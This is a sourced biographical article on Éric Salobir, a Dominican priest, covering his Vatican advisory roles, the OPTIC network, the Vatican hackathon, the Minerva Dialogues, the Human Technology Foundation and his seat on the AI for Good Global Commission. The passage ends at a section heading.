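# Eric Salobir: Dominican priest and advocate of technology ethics

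## From banking to the Dominican Order and Vatican advisory posts

Éric Salobir, born in 1970, is a French Dominican priest and former banker who acts as a go-between for the Catholic Church and Silicon Valley technology companies. He started OPTIC, a network on technology and ethics, in 2012 and is president of the Human Technology Foundation, which advises governments and companies on digital ethics. He is best known for bringing technology executives and Vatican officials together, usually in private.

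### Business school, Prague and Crédit Lyonnais

Most of what is known about Salobir's early career comes from Salobir himself. He graduated from the business school ISC Paris, began work in the economic and trade section of the French Embassy in Prague, and then worked in investment banking at Crédit Lyonnais (now LCL) in Paris, according to *Commissioner — Father Eric Salobir*, a current biography on the site of AI for Good, a United Nations programme on AI. The site of the Council for Inclusive Capitalism, a group of business leaders, and AI Commons' *Eric Salobir*, an older biography, list the same steps in nearly the same words. The three pages therefore count as a single source, probably Salobir or his staff. None of them gives dates for events before 2000.

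Salobir's account of his career in *Dieu et la Silicon Valley* ("God and Silicon Valley") (2020), his book arguing that the technology industry lacks a sense of the sacred, goes straight from business school to the bank without mentioning Prague. He says he stayed at the bank for three years, which would put his arrival at around 1997, and that he optimised the accounts of large clients. In a podcast interview from about 2018, Purpose Nation's *Father Eric Salobir, O.P*, he spoke of mergers and acquisitions instead. He may have done both as a junior banker over three years.

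In the book, Salobir writes that he left banking to go where he felt called, though he doesn't disown those years, which he found fascinating. He recalls that just before he began studying theology, the people around him seemed to badly lack joy and hope, and many wondered what their work was for. He told the Purpose Nation podcast that he had a good income and a nice life, but what mattered to him happened outside office hours. He led a scout group at weekends and went to prayer groups in the evening, and the job paid for the rest. He said that he long avoided asking himself whether he should become a priest, but that when he did ask, "the answer was obviously yes".

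Cassini (2018), in *Frère Eric Salobir, le prêtre qui connecte le pape*, a profile for the newspaper *Le Monde*, adds that he broke the news to a superior who was about to promote him, and that his parents, both teachers, had hoped for a more conventional future. These accounts are broadly consistent, but they all come from Salobir, nearly two decades after the event, and Cassini quotes nobody who knew him at the bank. Nicolas Tenaillon, the friend she quotes about Salobir's first career, met him later, when both were studying theology. Tenaillon thought that career showed in Salobir's ease with powerful people and his great skill at raising money.

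### What he joined

The Order of Preachers, better known as the Dominicans, is a Catholic religious order that dates from the 13th century and devotes itself to study and preaching. Its members are friars, many of them also priests. Unlike monks, they don't spend their lives inside one monastery. Salobir compares their houses to home ports, which the friars are as glad to leave as to come back to. Like the Franciscans, who began in the same period, the Dominicans are a mendicant order, meaning they originally lived on alms and not on income from land.

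Salobir says he chose the Dominicans because they put the intellect first and like to pass on what they know. He illustrates this with a story from around 1300, when someone had invented spectacles but would not share the secret. A friar named Alessandro della Spina worked out how to make a pair and then taught the method to everyone. Salobir takes the Order's approach to preaching from Thomas Aquinas, its most famous theologian, who wrote of contemplating and then handing on the results. Salobir writes that in practice this means listening to the world before talking to it.

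He also uses this history to justify his later work with technology. His favourite precedent is Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican who wrote about the new science of cybernetics in *Le Monde* in December 1948 and warned that "machines for governing" might one day produce statistical happiness while sacrificing justice. Salobir's list of learned friars and priests is flattering, but he also recalls that the Inquisition's prison in Rome held Giordano Bruno, another Dominican, before the authorities burned him.

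Salobir entered the Dominican Order in 2000. He told Purpose Nation that he resigned from the bank in a day and "jumped into the novitiate", the trial period in which a newcomer lives by an order's rule before taking vows. Overnight he had no money, no social standing and nothing to do except pray and study. After a year he went on to study philosophy and theology. The biographies give no date for his ordination.

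### Radio, a Lent website and television

Salobir says his media career began by accident. During the novitiate he met a journalist who ran a Christian radio station, and she offered him a small job there. A year later she left to get married and made him chief editor. He doesn't name the station in the interview, but it must be ROC FM, since both the Council for Inclusive Capitalism and AI Commons list him as its former editor-in-chief. Both also list him as a board member of a radio federation, which the Council calls the French Federation of Christian Radios and AI Commons calls the Federation of French Radio Stations. The Council's version is more likely, given that he edited a small religious station. Neither page gives dates.

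The best-documented of these projects is *Retraite dans la ville* ("Retreat in the city"), an online retreat for Lent, the weeks of prayer and fasting before Easter. It was meant to let people with jobs and children follow a retreat without going away. Cassini reports that Salobir set up the site in Lille in 2002 and that it carried a video sermon every Sunday, when few people in France were using the web this way. Salobir, however, told Purpose Nation that the retreat came two years after he took over the radio station, while he was still a student, which would make it 2003 or later. He also said "we started", so the site was a joint effort of the Lille friars and perhaps less his own creation than the *Le Monde* profile suggests.

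The site grew after his involvement ended. In a job advertisement, *Chargé de Communication (H/F)* (2022), Retraite dans la ville said it had more than 160,000 subscribers. By then it was the preaching portal of the Dominican Province of France, with retreats for Advent as well as Lent, a site for children and another that answers questions about the faith.

After Lille, according to Cassini, the Dominicans put him in charge of the website of *Le Jour du Seigneur* ("The Lord's Day"), the Catholic programme that the public channel France 2 broadcasts on Sundays. Salobir says he ran the web television around the show for a couple of years. His biographies enlarge the role, which at AI Commons becomes responsibility for Catholic digital media production for France 2. Cassini's narrower description is safer and makes clear that Salobir worked for the Order, not the channel.

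AI Commons also lists Salobir as a board member of the Catholic media company Aleteia and of an Italian foundation for evangelisation through the media, and as a teacher of digital communication at the Catholic University of Paris. *Fr. Eric Salobir o.p*, a biography from Initiatives of Change, a foundation that hosts conferences in Switzerland, includes the teaching post but not the board seats. AI for Good's current biography mentions none of the three. He may well have given them up, but no dated record shows when he held them.

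### The Order's government in Rome

Before the end of 2011, Salobir moved from French media work to a post in the general curia, the central government of the Dominican Order. The curia is based at Santa Sabina in Rome and works for the Master of the Order, whom delegates elect at a general chapter. The Order of Preachers' *Officials of the General Curia* lists a vicar, who is the Master's deputy, and a procurator general. It also lists assistants for regions such as Africa or Asia Pacific, or for aspects of the friars' life such as study and formation. The general promoters each have a single field, such as the nuns, the laity or social communication.

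Salobir was responsible for communication. The Order of Preachers' *New General Promoter of Social Communication*, a 2026 notice about Patrick Briscoe, who has the job now, gives an idea of the role. Briscoe is to support the Order's provinces in their communication work, get them to cooperate and help shape a worldwide strategy for preaching through the media. Salobir's biographies describe his brief as "media and technology". "Technology" isn't in the official title, and he may have added the subject himself as his interests changed.

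Salobir held the post by December 2011, when a Vatican bulletin called him the Order's general assistant for social communications, and still held it in April 2017, when another called him its promoter general. His tenure ended within about two years. The Order of Preachers' *Fr Javier Abanto Silva is the New Promoter for Communications*, an undated notice, says that the Master, Bruno Cadoré, had appointed a Peruvian radio director to succeed Salobir, "who has concluded his tenure". Cadoré must have made the appointment before his own term as Master ended, and *Filipino chosen as first Asian head of the Dominicans* (Gomes, 2019) reports that Gerard Timoner was elected to succeed Cadoré in July 2019.

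### Consultor to a changing department

His Vatican standing is separate from his rank in the Order. The pope heads the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which works through departments similar to a state's ministries. Each department has members, mostly cardinals and bishops, who take part in its decisions. It may also have consultors, outside experts whom the pope appoints to give advice but not to make decisions. A consultor's post is part-time and doesn't make its holder a Vatican official.

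Two popes have appointed Salobir to Vatican advisory posts. The Vatican Information Service's *Other Pontifical Acts* (2011) records that on 29 December 2011 Benedict XVI named him one of eleven new consultors of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications. The others included the editors of the Vatican's newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano* and of the Italian Catholic daily *Avvenire*. On 12 April 2017 Pope Francis named him a consultor of the Secretariat for Communication, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignation of archbishop of Białystok, Poland, and appointment of successor* (2017), a bulletin that covers several appointments.

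The Vatican's media had grown up as separate offices, each with its own management. Pope Francis set up the Secretariat for Communications on 27 June 2015 to oversee them all, as the Catholic News Agency reported, and it absorbed the old Pontifical Council. He appointed its members in 2016 and its consultors in 2017. Glatz's *Pope makes 13 appointments to Vatican Secretariat for Communications* lists six priests, six laymen and one laywoman as consultors, and describes them as an advisory body separate from the 16 members. The Secretariat later changed its name to the Dicastery for Communication. "Dicastery" is the general word for a Vatican department.

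Some biographies call Salobir a consultor of the Pontifical Council, while others, such as Zermatt Summit's *Eric Salobir*, call him a consultor of the Secretariat. They may therefore describe the same role at different dates. The old title also stayed in use after the council ceased to exist, as when the host of the Purpose Nation interview introduced him as a consultant to the Pontifical Council in about 2018.

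*Le Monde*'s date is harder to defend. Cassini wrote in July 2018 that the Church had made Salobir its official expert on technology, with the title of consultor, five years earlier. That points to 2013, about a year and a half too late. She also uses "five years ago" for a breakfast in Palo Alto that got him thinking about the ethics of technology, but Salobir writes that he landed in northern California in July 2014, so she seems to have used the figure loosely. "Official expert on technology" also overstates his role. Both appointments were to bodies that deal with communication, and both announcements identified him by his communications post in the Order without mentioning technology.

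It is unclear whether he is still a consultor. Consultors serve five-year terms, which fits the gap between his two appointments and means his second term would have ended in April 2022. That September, the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2022) listed ten new consultors, and he was not among them. His absence is weak evidence that he had left, because such bulletins announce additions. When another department, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, announced new consultors in August 2026, it said they would join those already serving.

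The Vatican's *Dicastero per la Comunicazione*, the official list of the department's members and staff, is better evidence that he kept the post. A copy from June 2026 includes Salobir as one of 21 consultors. The list has been edited since 2017, as it has all ten of the 2022 appointees but only nine of the thirteen from 2017, and his name stayed on when others were removed. But his entry still carries the Dominican title that he had given up by 2019, and the list isn't fully up to date. It leaves out Cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle, even though GMA News's *What is the Vatican's Dicastery for Communication?* had reported in April 2026 that Pope Leo XIV had appointed him a member. Either the Vatican renewed Salobir's term without much publicity, or nobody removed his name.

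Salobir's less formal titles are not as well documented. AI for Good and the Council for Inclusive Capitalism both call him an "expert to the Holy See", a phrase that appears in neither of his papal appointments. It may be a paraphrase of "consultor", or it may refer to a different role, since AI Commons also lists him as an expert for the Holy See's delegation to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture. Initiatives of Change says he helped reorganise the Vatican's media. He could easily have advised on that work as a consultor to the department in charge of it, but the only source for this claim, as for the UNESCO post, is a biography of the kind speakers usually supply themselves.

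## OPTIC and the meetings between the Vatican and Silicon Valley

OPTIC began in 2012, while Salobir was running communications for the Dominicans. The "OP" stands for Order of Preachers, as does the O.P. that friars write after their names. Sources differ on what "TIC" stands for. The Order of Preachers' *Tech to Preach* (2015), a poster for a Catholic hackathon, gives "Technology, Information, and Communication", while the International Dominican Foundation's *Order of Preachers for Technology, Informatics & Communication* has "Informatics" instead of "Information". The poster is probably closer to the original, because TIC is the usual French abbreviation for information and communication technologies.

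### Who founded OPTIC

Cassini writes that Salobir created OPTIC, and the host of the Purpose Nation podcast called him its founder. Heilweil (2019) credits the Dominicans in *Deliver Us From A.I.?*, a report for *Fortune*. So does the Catholic news site Crux, which interviewed Salobir in March 2018 and adds that the Holy See was OPTIC's patron. Salobir also credits the Order, writing that it "inspired" the network's creation, and describes himself as the coordinator.

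These versions are easy to reconcile, since Salobir was responsible for the subject within the Order. According to the Order of Preachers' undated notice *Fr Scott Has Completed His Tenure as Promoter of the Internet*, the Master merged the office that looked after the Order's websites into Salobir's. Setting up a technology network was part of that role. It seems fairest to say that the Order founded OPTIC and that Salobir started and led it on the Order's behalf.

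OPTIC's purpose in 2012 is harder to establish. In his book Salobir says the Order wanted a network on the ethics of new technologies from the start. But the 2015 poster advertised a weekend of turning ideas into tools for preaching, and he told Purpose Nation that participants in the first hackathons, two in San Francisco and one in Paris, looked for ways to help parishes communicate or commuters pray. Cassini writes that he created OPTIC in 2012 to give substance to ideas that came to him over a breakfast in California, but by her own count the breakfast took place in 2013, so that can't be right. Perhaps OPTIC began as a project on how the Church could use technology and turned to ethics after he got to know the people who make it.

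### The train from Berkeley

Salobir writes that he went to northern California in July 2014 for a conference at the Dominican school of theology in Berkeley. The theme, "Athens and Jerusalem", was whether philosophy and theology can still find a common language. He enjoyed the question but thought it too far from economics, science and engineering, joking that Alexandria was missing from between Athens and Jerusalem. So he took the train to Silicon Valley, some 50 km to the south, where so much was going on.

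Over a long breakfast in Palo Alto, Reid Hoffman, the billionaire co-founder of LinkedIn, told Salobir that creating companies was all very well but wondered what one ought to bring to society. Salobir says this made him see how urgent the ethical questions were. Cassini's rough date of "five years ago" would put the breakfast in about 2013. It probably took place that summer or later, unless Salobir had made an earlier trip that his book leaves out.

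Salobir writes that he owes the path he has taken since then to Hoffman, and he dedicates the book partly to him. By 2018, Cassini reports, Salobir was also close to James Manyika, then head of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm. Salobir had also met Mustafa Suleyman of the AI company DeepMind and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He was reluctant to name others because some executives feared that being seen with a Catholic priest would involve their companies.

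### A network with two kinds of independence

At its height, OPTIC was part research network and part private club. Salobir told Purpose Nation that it gathered academics, engineers, regulators and people from charities around one topic, looked for what the public debate had missed, then wrote a white paper or held a conference. Cassini lists AI, human enhancement, blockchain and democracy, and technology in health among the topics. OPTIC's scientific committee included Antoine Petit, the president of France's national research centre CNRS, Joichi Ito of the MIT Media Lab and Nozha Boujemaa of the French computer science institute Inria. Bruno Cadoré, then Master of the Dominican Order, was also a member.

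In his book, Salobir mentions working groups in Boston, Montreal, Geneva, Toronto, Paris and Berkeley. The network's size is unclear. The International Dominican Foundation says it has several thousand members. OPTIC told Heilweil in 2019 that it had worked with more than a thousand experts, though this may only mean that they attended an event.

Salobir told Heilweil that OPTIC would soon publish a report on AI in insurance, prepared with academics, regulators, insurers and technology companies in Europe and Canada. He worried that insurers would use AI to predict who was likely to fall ill and charge those people more. Insurance spreads the cost of bad luck across everyone who pays in, and the better an insurer can predict illness, the less of that cost healthy people share.

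In March 2018 Salobir told Crux about a scheme in France to help young entrepreneurs bring their business models into line with Catholic social teaching. This was probably OPTIC's start-up accelerator, which Heilweil found was no longer active by November 2019.

OPTIC's private meetings lasted up to three days and followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. Salobir argued that chief executives need somewhere to talk freely because they get the blame when something goes wrong and no credit when it doesn't. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told Heilweil that he had attended one of the meetings in 2019, on the ethics of AI and whether the technology would centralise or democratise power. Green thought OPTIC was unusual among Church-linked groups because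 it wanted the technologists to benefit as well.

Descriptions of OPTIC's independence from the Church vary with the date and the part of the Church meant. In 2018 Crux reported that OPTIC acted independently under a group of lay men and women of mixed religious backgrounds, and Cassini called it independent of the Dominicans, although their Master sat on its committee. In 2020 Salobir said only that OPTIC was independent of the Vatican. He told Purpose Nation that the network was non-denominational but worked from a Christian idea of what a human being is.

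The Order of Preachers now describes OPTIC as a project "directly overseen by the Master of the Order" in *The OPTIC network offers a kit of activities to raise awareness*. The same statement appears in the Dominicans of Canada's *OPTIC, preaching at the digital frontier* (2024). Either OPTIC returned to the Order's control after 2018, or the lay oversight never replaced the Master's. The first seems more likely, because by then the Human Technology Foundation had taken on much of the work with companies and governments.

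OPTIC's later activities also look more Dominican. According to the Order of Preachers' *“Memorandum of Understanding” signed between OPTIC Technology and The Angelicum* (2022), Salobir, still OPTIC's head, signed an agreement in March 2022 with the Angelicum, the Dominican university in Rome, to promote the ethical use of technology within the Church and the Order. OPTIC also supplies student chaplaincies with a kit for debates about films and television episodes, called Bright Mirror after the dystopian series *Black Mirror*. At the Dominican centre in Montreal, two business students led an evening on dating apps and asked whether the algorithms help people find a partner or keep them on the app as long as possible.

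### The Vatican hackathon

OPTIC's best-known public event was VHacks, the first hackathon at the Vatican, which Salobir co-chaired in March 2018. He told Purpose Nation that visiting Harvard MBA students had suggested the Church hold a hackathon. He suspects they expected a refusal, and they were surprised that it wouldn't be OPTIC's first. Greason and Kuritzkes describe VHacks in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson* as a joint effort of Vatican officials, OPTIC and students from Harvard and MIT.

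The hackathon took place in March 2018, not in February as Salobir writes in his book. On 27 February, Burger (2018) announced it for 8–11 March in *These 120 hackers have Pope Francis' support*, and Cassini watched the students getting ready to start on Friday 9 March. They worked in the Hotel Columbus, just outside the Vatican.

About 120 students from around 60 universities took part, though Salobir told Purpose Nation there were 130, along with 30 to 40 mentors and some observers and journalists. The organisers paid part of the travel costs so that money wouldn't keep people out. Salobir said Catholics were a minority of the participants, who also included Sikhs, Buddhists, Muslims, Jews, other Christians and people with no religion. Salesforce, Google and Microsoft sent staff as mentors.

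The Vatican set three themes: social inclusion, dialogue between religions, and help for migrants and refugees. The organisers drew up about fifteen specific problems for each theme. Each of the 24 teams chose one problem and had 36 hours to design and pitch a website or app. A panel of sponsors and Vatican officials then picked a winner for each theme.

One proposal was to use face recognition to help migrants find separated relatives. Salobir calls it a false good idea. The Pope's specialist on refugees pointed out that the migrants' persecutors could use the same system to track them down. Anyone with a photograph could run a search, and the software could not easily distinguish relatives from persecutors. Better engineering would not have helped much, since a more accurate search would also make it easier for persecutors to find their victims.

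The jury preferred a tool that let migrants build a financial history from their odd jobs and other income. A newcomer may earn enough to pay rent but be unable to get a flat because they have no record of that income that a landlord would accept. Salobir doesn't name the project, but it matches Credit/Ability, which won five Georgetown students the migrants and refugees category, according to the Georgetown University Library's *Georgetown Team Wins Migrant Refugee Category VHacks*. Georgetown University reports that donors had put the team in touch with faith-based organisations so that it could check the idea against real conditions and find possible guarantors of housing finance for refugees.

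Salobir doesn't compare the two proposals any further, but a migrant would choose to show a landlord a financial record, whereas a stranger could search for a migrant's face without the migrant knowing. He admits that the financial tool probably wasn't disruptive. He saw the novelty in the intention to use technology to improve the world, and in getting cardinals and bishops to look at something most of them knew little about.

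Duo Collegare, an online platform that connects volunteers with organisations, won for interfaith dialogue. Co.unity, a job board for homeless people, won for social inclusion, and Salobir liked it very much. Residents would each put in a little money for a job such as cleaning a neglected park, and people staying in shelters would sign up for the work at a booth in the shelter, with help from volunteers. The workers would earn a decent wage, and their neighbours would get to know them.

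There is no public evidence that anyone used the three winning projects after the hackathon. Each winning team received $2,000 to develop its idea further, according to Poets&Quants' *How Some Harvard MBAs Hacked Their Way to the Vatican* (2018). A Vatican communications official told journalists that Pope Francis wanted the projects to become a reality, the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Opens the Doors to Hacking* reports. Salobir told Crux that his "personal dream" was to have some of them ready for a meeting of bishops on young people that October. In his book two years later, he reports the jury's praise for the financial tool but does not mention any migrant finding a home with it.

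The hackathon was more successful as a meeting. The Vatican's head of culture tried on a virtual reality headset. Salobir expected at most a hundred people at Sunday morning Mass in the crypt of St Peter's, but he told Purpose Nation that all the participants came and that many non-Catholics asked for a blessing. He had also hoped the hackathon would make the Church's links with the technology industry more visible because, as he told Crux, most of the conversations take place "behind closed doors".

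### The Minerva Dialogues

The most important of those conversations are the Minerva Dialogues, closed meetings of technology leaders and Catholic officials held in Rome every year since 2016. They are named after Santa Maria sopra Minerva, a Dominican church. The Inquisition made Galileo renounce his astronomy in the church's convent in 1633. In *Why Silicon Valley Is Turning to the Catholic Church*, an article for The Atlantic, Wachtel (2026) reports that Hoffman found it "a little bit weird" to walk in voluntarily past portraits of inquisitors.

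There is no public list of participants. The Atlantic names Hoffman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Microsoft executive Kevin Scott and the Catholic philosopher Meghan Sullivan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI* adds Brian Green, who had also been to an OPTIC meeting in 2019, which may have been the same event. Hoffman has recruited other AI executives, telling them that the Catholics don't try to convert anyone and often just ask questions.

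He told The Atlantic about a discussion in the group of whether AI could one day decide criminal sentences. Hoffman thought it might make a better judge than a human if the technical problems were solved. A Catholic participant asked whether people don't have a right to be judged by other people. Hoffman's argument was about accuracy, and greater accuracy would not answer that question. The exchange illustrates Salobir's remark to the magazine that clergy and technologists run on "two different operating systems". The technologists tend to look at measurable results, while the Catholics also ask what people owe one another.

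Pope Francis made a similar point when he received the participants on 27 March 2023. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, Francis (2023) warned against leaving judgements about people to algorithms that process data on their past behaviour. Such data may contain society's prejudices, he said, and nobody should lose the chance to change because of what they did before. He also asked whether national and international institutions could hold technology companies to account. He described the participants as scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers, together with Vatican officials, theologians and ethicists.

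The Atlantic says that Salobir "helped found" the dialogues and that he came to Hoffman's doorstep in California. This is better evidence than the biographies on event sites, since Wachtel spoke to both men, but "helped" may mean that there were other founders, whom the article doesn't name. The article also doesn't say what Salobir did beyond approaching Hoffman, and the Vatican's 2023 documents don't mention him. He was probably a go-between who knew the executives and could bring them to Rome. This fits what he told Purpose Nation, that the Church and people in the industry had both asked him to bring them together.

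Cassini reported in July 2018 that Salobir had also arranged meetings in Rome between Pope Francis and leading Silicon Valley executives. Salobir told Purpose Nation about a conversation on AI that he and several technology leaders had with the Pope the previous September. These reports don't fit well with the account of Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI. In an interview quoted in AI and Faith's *The Engagements of Silicon Valley with the Vatican*, Benanti says that Francis first became personally involved in 2019, at a private audience where one executive pulled out a marked-up copy of a papal speech and said that they were scared too. Benanti may have meant the Pope's first meeting with the Minerva group as such.

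Salobir doesn't appear to run the dialogues now. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting* (2023) names the Dicastery for Culture and Education as the organiser. That department has existed only since 2022, so someone else must have organised the earlier meetings, and OPTIC may have been involved. In April 2026 The Atlantic still called Salobir a co-founder, but didn't say whether he attends.

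## The Human Technology Foundation and later public posts

The Human Technology Foundation (HTF) has become Salobir's main public affiliation, ahead of OPTIC. AI for Good calls the foundation an independent "think and do tank" that aims to promote people's well-being and greater respect for human rights.

### How it differs from OPTIC

AI for Good's biography says Salobir founded the HTF in 2016, four years after OPTIC. The Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *Human Technology Foundation*, an undated profile, gives 2012, OPTIC's date. The profile also credits the foundation with a network of several thousand members, just as the International Dominican Foundation credits OPTIC with one. It seems to treat the two as one organisation with a single history. The foundation more likely dates from 2016, although that date probably comes from Salobir or his staff. The profile lists operations in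 Paris, Montreal, San Francisco, Rome, Brussels and Geneva but doesn't say where the foundation began. Paris is the best guess because it is listed first.

It is less clear that Salobir founded the HTF himself. In 2021, a French government advisory council described him as the founder of OPTIC but only as president of the HTF's executive committee. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Éric Salobir*, a 2023 biography for a French economics conference, did the same. Only AI for Good's biography, the most recent of the three, also calls him the HTF's founder. He may have left this out before, or the foundation may have had several founders.

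OPTIC and the HTF present themselves differently. AI for Good describes OPTIC as a meeting place for experts in technology, ethics and spirituality, while the Council for Inclusive Capitalism's profile of the HTF mentions neither the Church nor the Dominicans. The difference is probably deliberate, or at least convenient. Some executives worried in 2018 about being seen with a Catholic priest, and a company or a French ministry can work more easily with a foundation that has a neutral name.

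In practice, the distinction between OPTIC and the HTF was unclear for years. In 2023 Les Rencontres Économiques still credited OPTIC with research in practical ethics and with helping policymakers and entrepreneurs judge the effects of technologies. The Council for Inclusive Capitalism describes the HTF in almost the same terms.

### Research, policy and companies

The Council for Inclusive Capitalism divides the HTF's work into research in practical ethics, support for politicians and other decision-makers, and support for large companies and entrepreneurs. In practical ethics, researchers start with a technology that people already use or soon will, and ask who benefits, who carries the risk and what the people in charge should do about it. One example is the study of AI in insurance that Salobir announced in 2019 under OPTIC's name.

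The HTF mainly coordinates such research. According to the Council for Inclusive Capitalism, the foundation runs international, multidisciplinary projects and links universities with business and the rest of society. That suggests a fairly small organisation that gets outside specialists to work together, as OPTIC did.

Les Rencontres Économiques says Salobir himself advises the heads of large companies and people in public policy on the ethics of disruptive technologies. It also mentions articles and reports but names none, and neither it nor the Council for Inclusive Capitalism says he wrote any of them. It is therefore safest to regard him as the head of the organisation responsible for them.

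Neither the Council for Inclusive Capitalism nor AI for Good names the HTF's clients or funders, so it is hard to know what "independent" means here. The foundation may be free of Church control but still rely on money from companies whose products it studies. An outsider could learn more from its accounts and a list of its clients.

### The National Digital Council

Salobir's first public post in France was on the National Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique), whose members the prime minister appoints. The Council advises and encourages public debate but cannot make rules. On 11 February 2021 the Conseil national du numérique (2021) published a dossier on its 21 members, several of whom had served before. Les Rencontres Économiques calls the Council independent, though the first press contact in the dossier was the office of Cédric O, then the minister responsible for digital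 affairs.

The members of the Conseil national du numérique included the computer scientist Gilles Dowek, the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, the economist Joëlle Toledano, the philosopher Anne Alombert and sitting members of parliament. The Council had earlier worked on digital identity, the health system and face recognition. For the new term, it borrowed the philosopher Michel Serres's description of the digital revolution as anthropological and set out to analyse what digital technology does to human beings. It wanted anthropologists, psychologists, sociologists and philosophers to take part.

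Salobir's background as a Dominican with degrees in philosophy and theology suits that programme, and his statement in the dossier was close to it. He wrote that technologies change the people who use them, so that "we are produced by our own products". He hoped to help bring about technologies that respect the common good and the environment. The month before, *Le Figaro* had published an interview with him under a headline saying that technologies must not treat people as the variable to adjust when a compromise is needed.

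The dossier's biography of Salobir is similar to the ones on event sites and includes the same claim that he helped reorganise the Vatican's media. Members probably supplied their own texts, so publication by a state body doesn't make the claim any better attested. But the dossier also calls him the co-founder of *Retraite dans la ville*, which is further evidence that the Lent website was a joint project.

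The clearest product of his time there is a 120-page book, *Civilisation numérique. Ouvrons le débat !* ("Digital civilisation: let's open the debate"). The Conseil national du numérique (2022) presented it in a press release of 15 February 2022 as a short synthesis of the members' thinking, free to read online, and a call for collective debate. The release dates the book to February 2021, which must be a mistake, because the members had only just taken their seats then. It lists Salobir among more than a dozen members behind the book, along with the co-chairs Gilles Babinet and Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, but doesn't identify who wrote each part.

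Les Rencontres Économiques still listed him as a member of the Council in 2023. AI for Good's 2026 biography mentions even his first job in Prague but not the Council, so he had probably left by then.

### The Legion of Honour

According to the same biography, the French president named Salobir a *chevalier* (knight) of the Legion of Honour, France's highest order of merit, by a decree of 13 July 2023. *Chevalier* is the order's usual entry rank. The only evidence for the award is AI for Good's text, which probably came from Salobir or the HTF. But such decrees are public, so a false claim would be easy to expose, and the exact date makes this claim more credible than most of the undated posts in his biographies.

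AI for Good adds that the minister for Europe and foreign affairs conferred the distinction, which could mean that the minister presented the medal or only that the foreign ministry had nominated Salobir. Either would suggest that the government was honoring his international work more than his seat on the National Digital Council, but the biography gives no reason for the award.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

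Salobir's newest and most prominent post is with the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched on 2 July 2026. The ITU has also held a yearly AI for Good summit since 2017. The commission is meant to bring together people who build AI, use it on a large scale or make policy. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, are co-chairs for an initial term, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*. The ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is the permanent vice-chair, and the ITU supplies the secretariat.

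The commission has no regulatory powers. According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us*, its members meet once a year at the summit, examine how AI is developing and issue "calls to action", short statements of shared priorities with concrete initiatives attached. The commission's three subjects are public trust in AI, access to it (especially in developing countries) and its use against global problems. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* lists more issues, including the concentration of computing power and data, the lack of reliable data in many languages, and how growing reliance on generative AI could affect judgement and learning, especially among young people. This last issue is the closest to what Salobir wrote in 2021 about people and their products.

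Salobir was a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission. Salesforce's launch announcement, *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026), lists him among 44 people, as president of the Human Technology Foundation and "Expert to the Holy See". No one else on the list has a religious affiliation. His Holy See title doesn't make him the Vatican's delegate, and the Holy See has no seat of its own on the commission.

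Salesforce's announcement doesn't explain the choice of members, but Salobir did have connections. Salesforce had sent mentors to the Vatican hackathon, and another founding member, James Manyika, who now works at Google, was close to Salobir in 2018.

Of the 44 people on the list, 28 come from companies or an industry association and 14 from governments and intergovernmental organisations. The other two are Salobir and Jesper Brodin, who chairs The B Team, a non-profit group led largely by business figures. Before the complete list was out, Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, described the commission as "full of Big Tech executives". That description fits the members from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the 28 also include the heads of a drug company, a steelmaker and a cheese producer.

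The AI for Good Global Commission at first listed civil society on its website among the groups it brought together. It later removed that mention and added that new commissioners would join with a wider range of expertise and "stakeholder perspectives", so the balance may change. For now, Salobir comes closest to representing civil society, although his foundation lists large companies among those it supports.

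The first meeting took place in Geneva during the summit of 7–10 July, and Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) had given the date as 8 July. Benioff told Axios beforehand that it would focus on AI infrastructure, trust and safety, and faster progress in health, education, food security and disaster response. Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin chaired it together after holding a public conversation. Kagame says on his website that the commission must keep AI from widening existing divisions and that its agreements must lead to "tangible and practical outcomes".

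The results were general. In the ITU's press release on the week, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), the commissioners call for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI. The release's most specific measure on trust is a new focus group on AI agents, which will work on digital identity and on keeping agents accountable, but the ITU attributes it to AI for Good, not the commission. Neither the ITU nor Kagame's website quotes Salobir or mentions whether he attended.

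Outside observers doubted that the commission could achieve much. Axios noted that governments disagree widely about regulating AI, and suggested the group might do best at bringing the technology to the 2.2 billion people still offline. Munga, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, noted in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026) that several other UN bodies and forums on AI had met in Geneva the same month with similar agendas. Her main evidence is the record of the Broadband Commission, the ITU and UNESCO body on which the new one is modelled. Over fifteen years, it made more than seventy policy recommendations and gave rise to a lasting project to connect schools, but it missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online; only 36% of people in Africa use the internet.

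Munga does see an opening for Africa in the number of African policymakers on the commission and in the money its corporate members could help raise. She also proposes a way for the commission to avoid duplicating the other bodies. The UN's new scientific panel on AI will report every year on the technology's benefits and risks but is not allowed to prescribe policy, so the commission could use those findings to work out what governments and companies should do.

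## His book, his public case and the objections to it

Salobir makes his fullest case for working with technology companies in *Dieu et la Silicon Valley*, which the Paris publisher Buchet-Chastel published in March 2020. The title page credits Sven Ortoli as his collaborator. Salobir writes that his publisher persuaded him to use the first person, and that he formed most of the book's convictions in conversations with OPTIC's members. He promises not to evangelise but warns readers that he writes from his faith. He wrote the book's passages on AI more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

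### Tools that change their users

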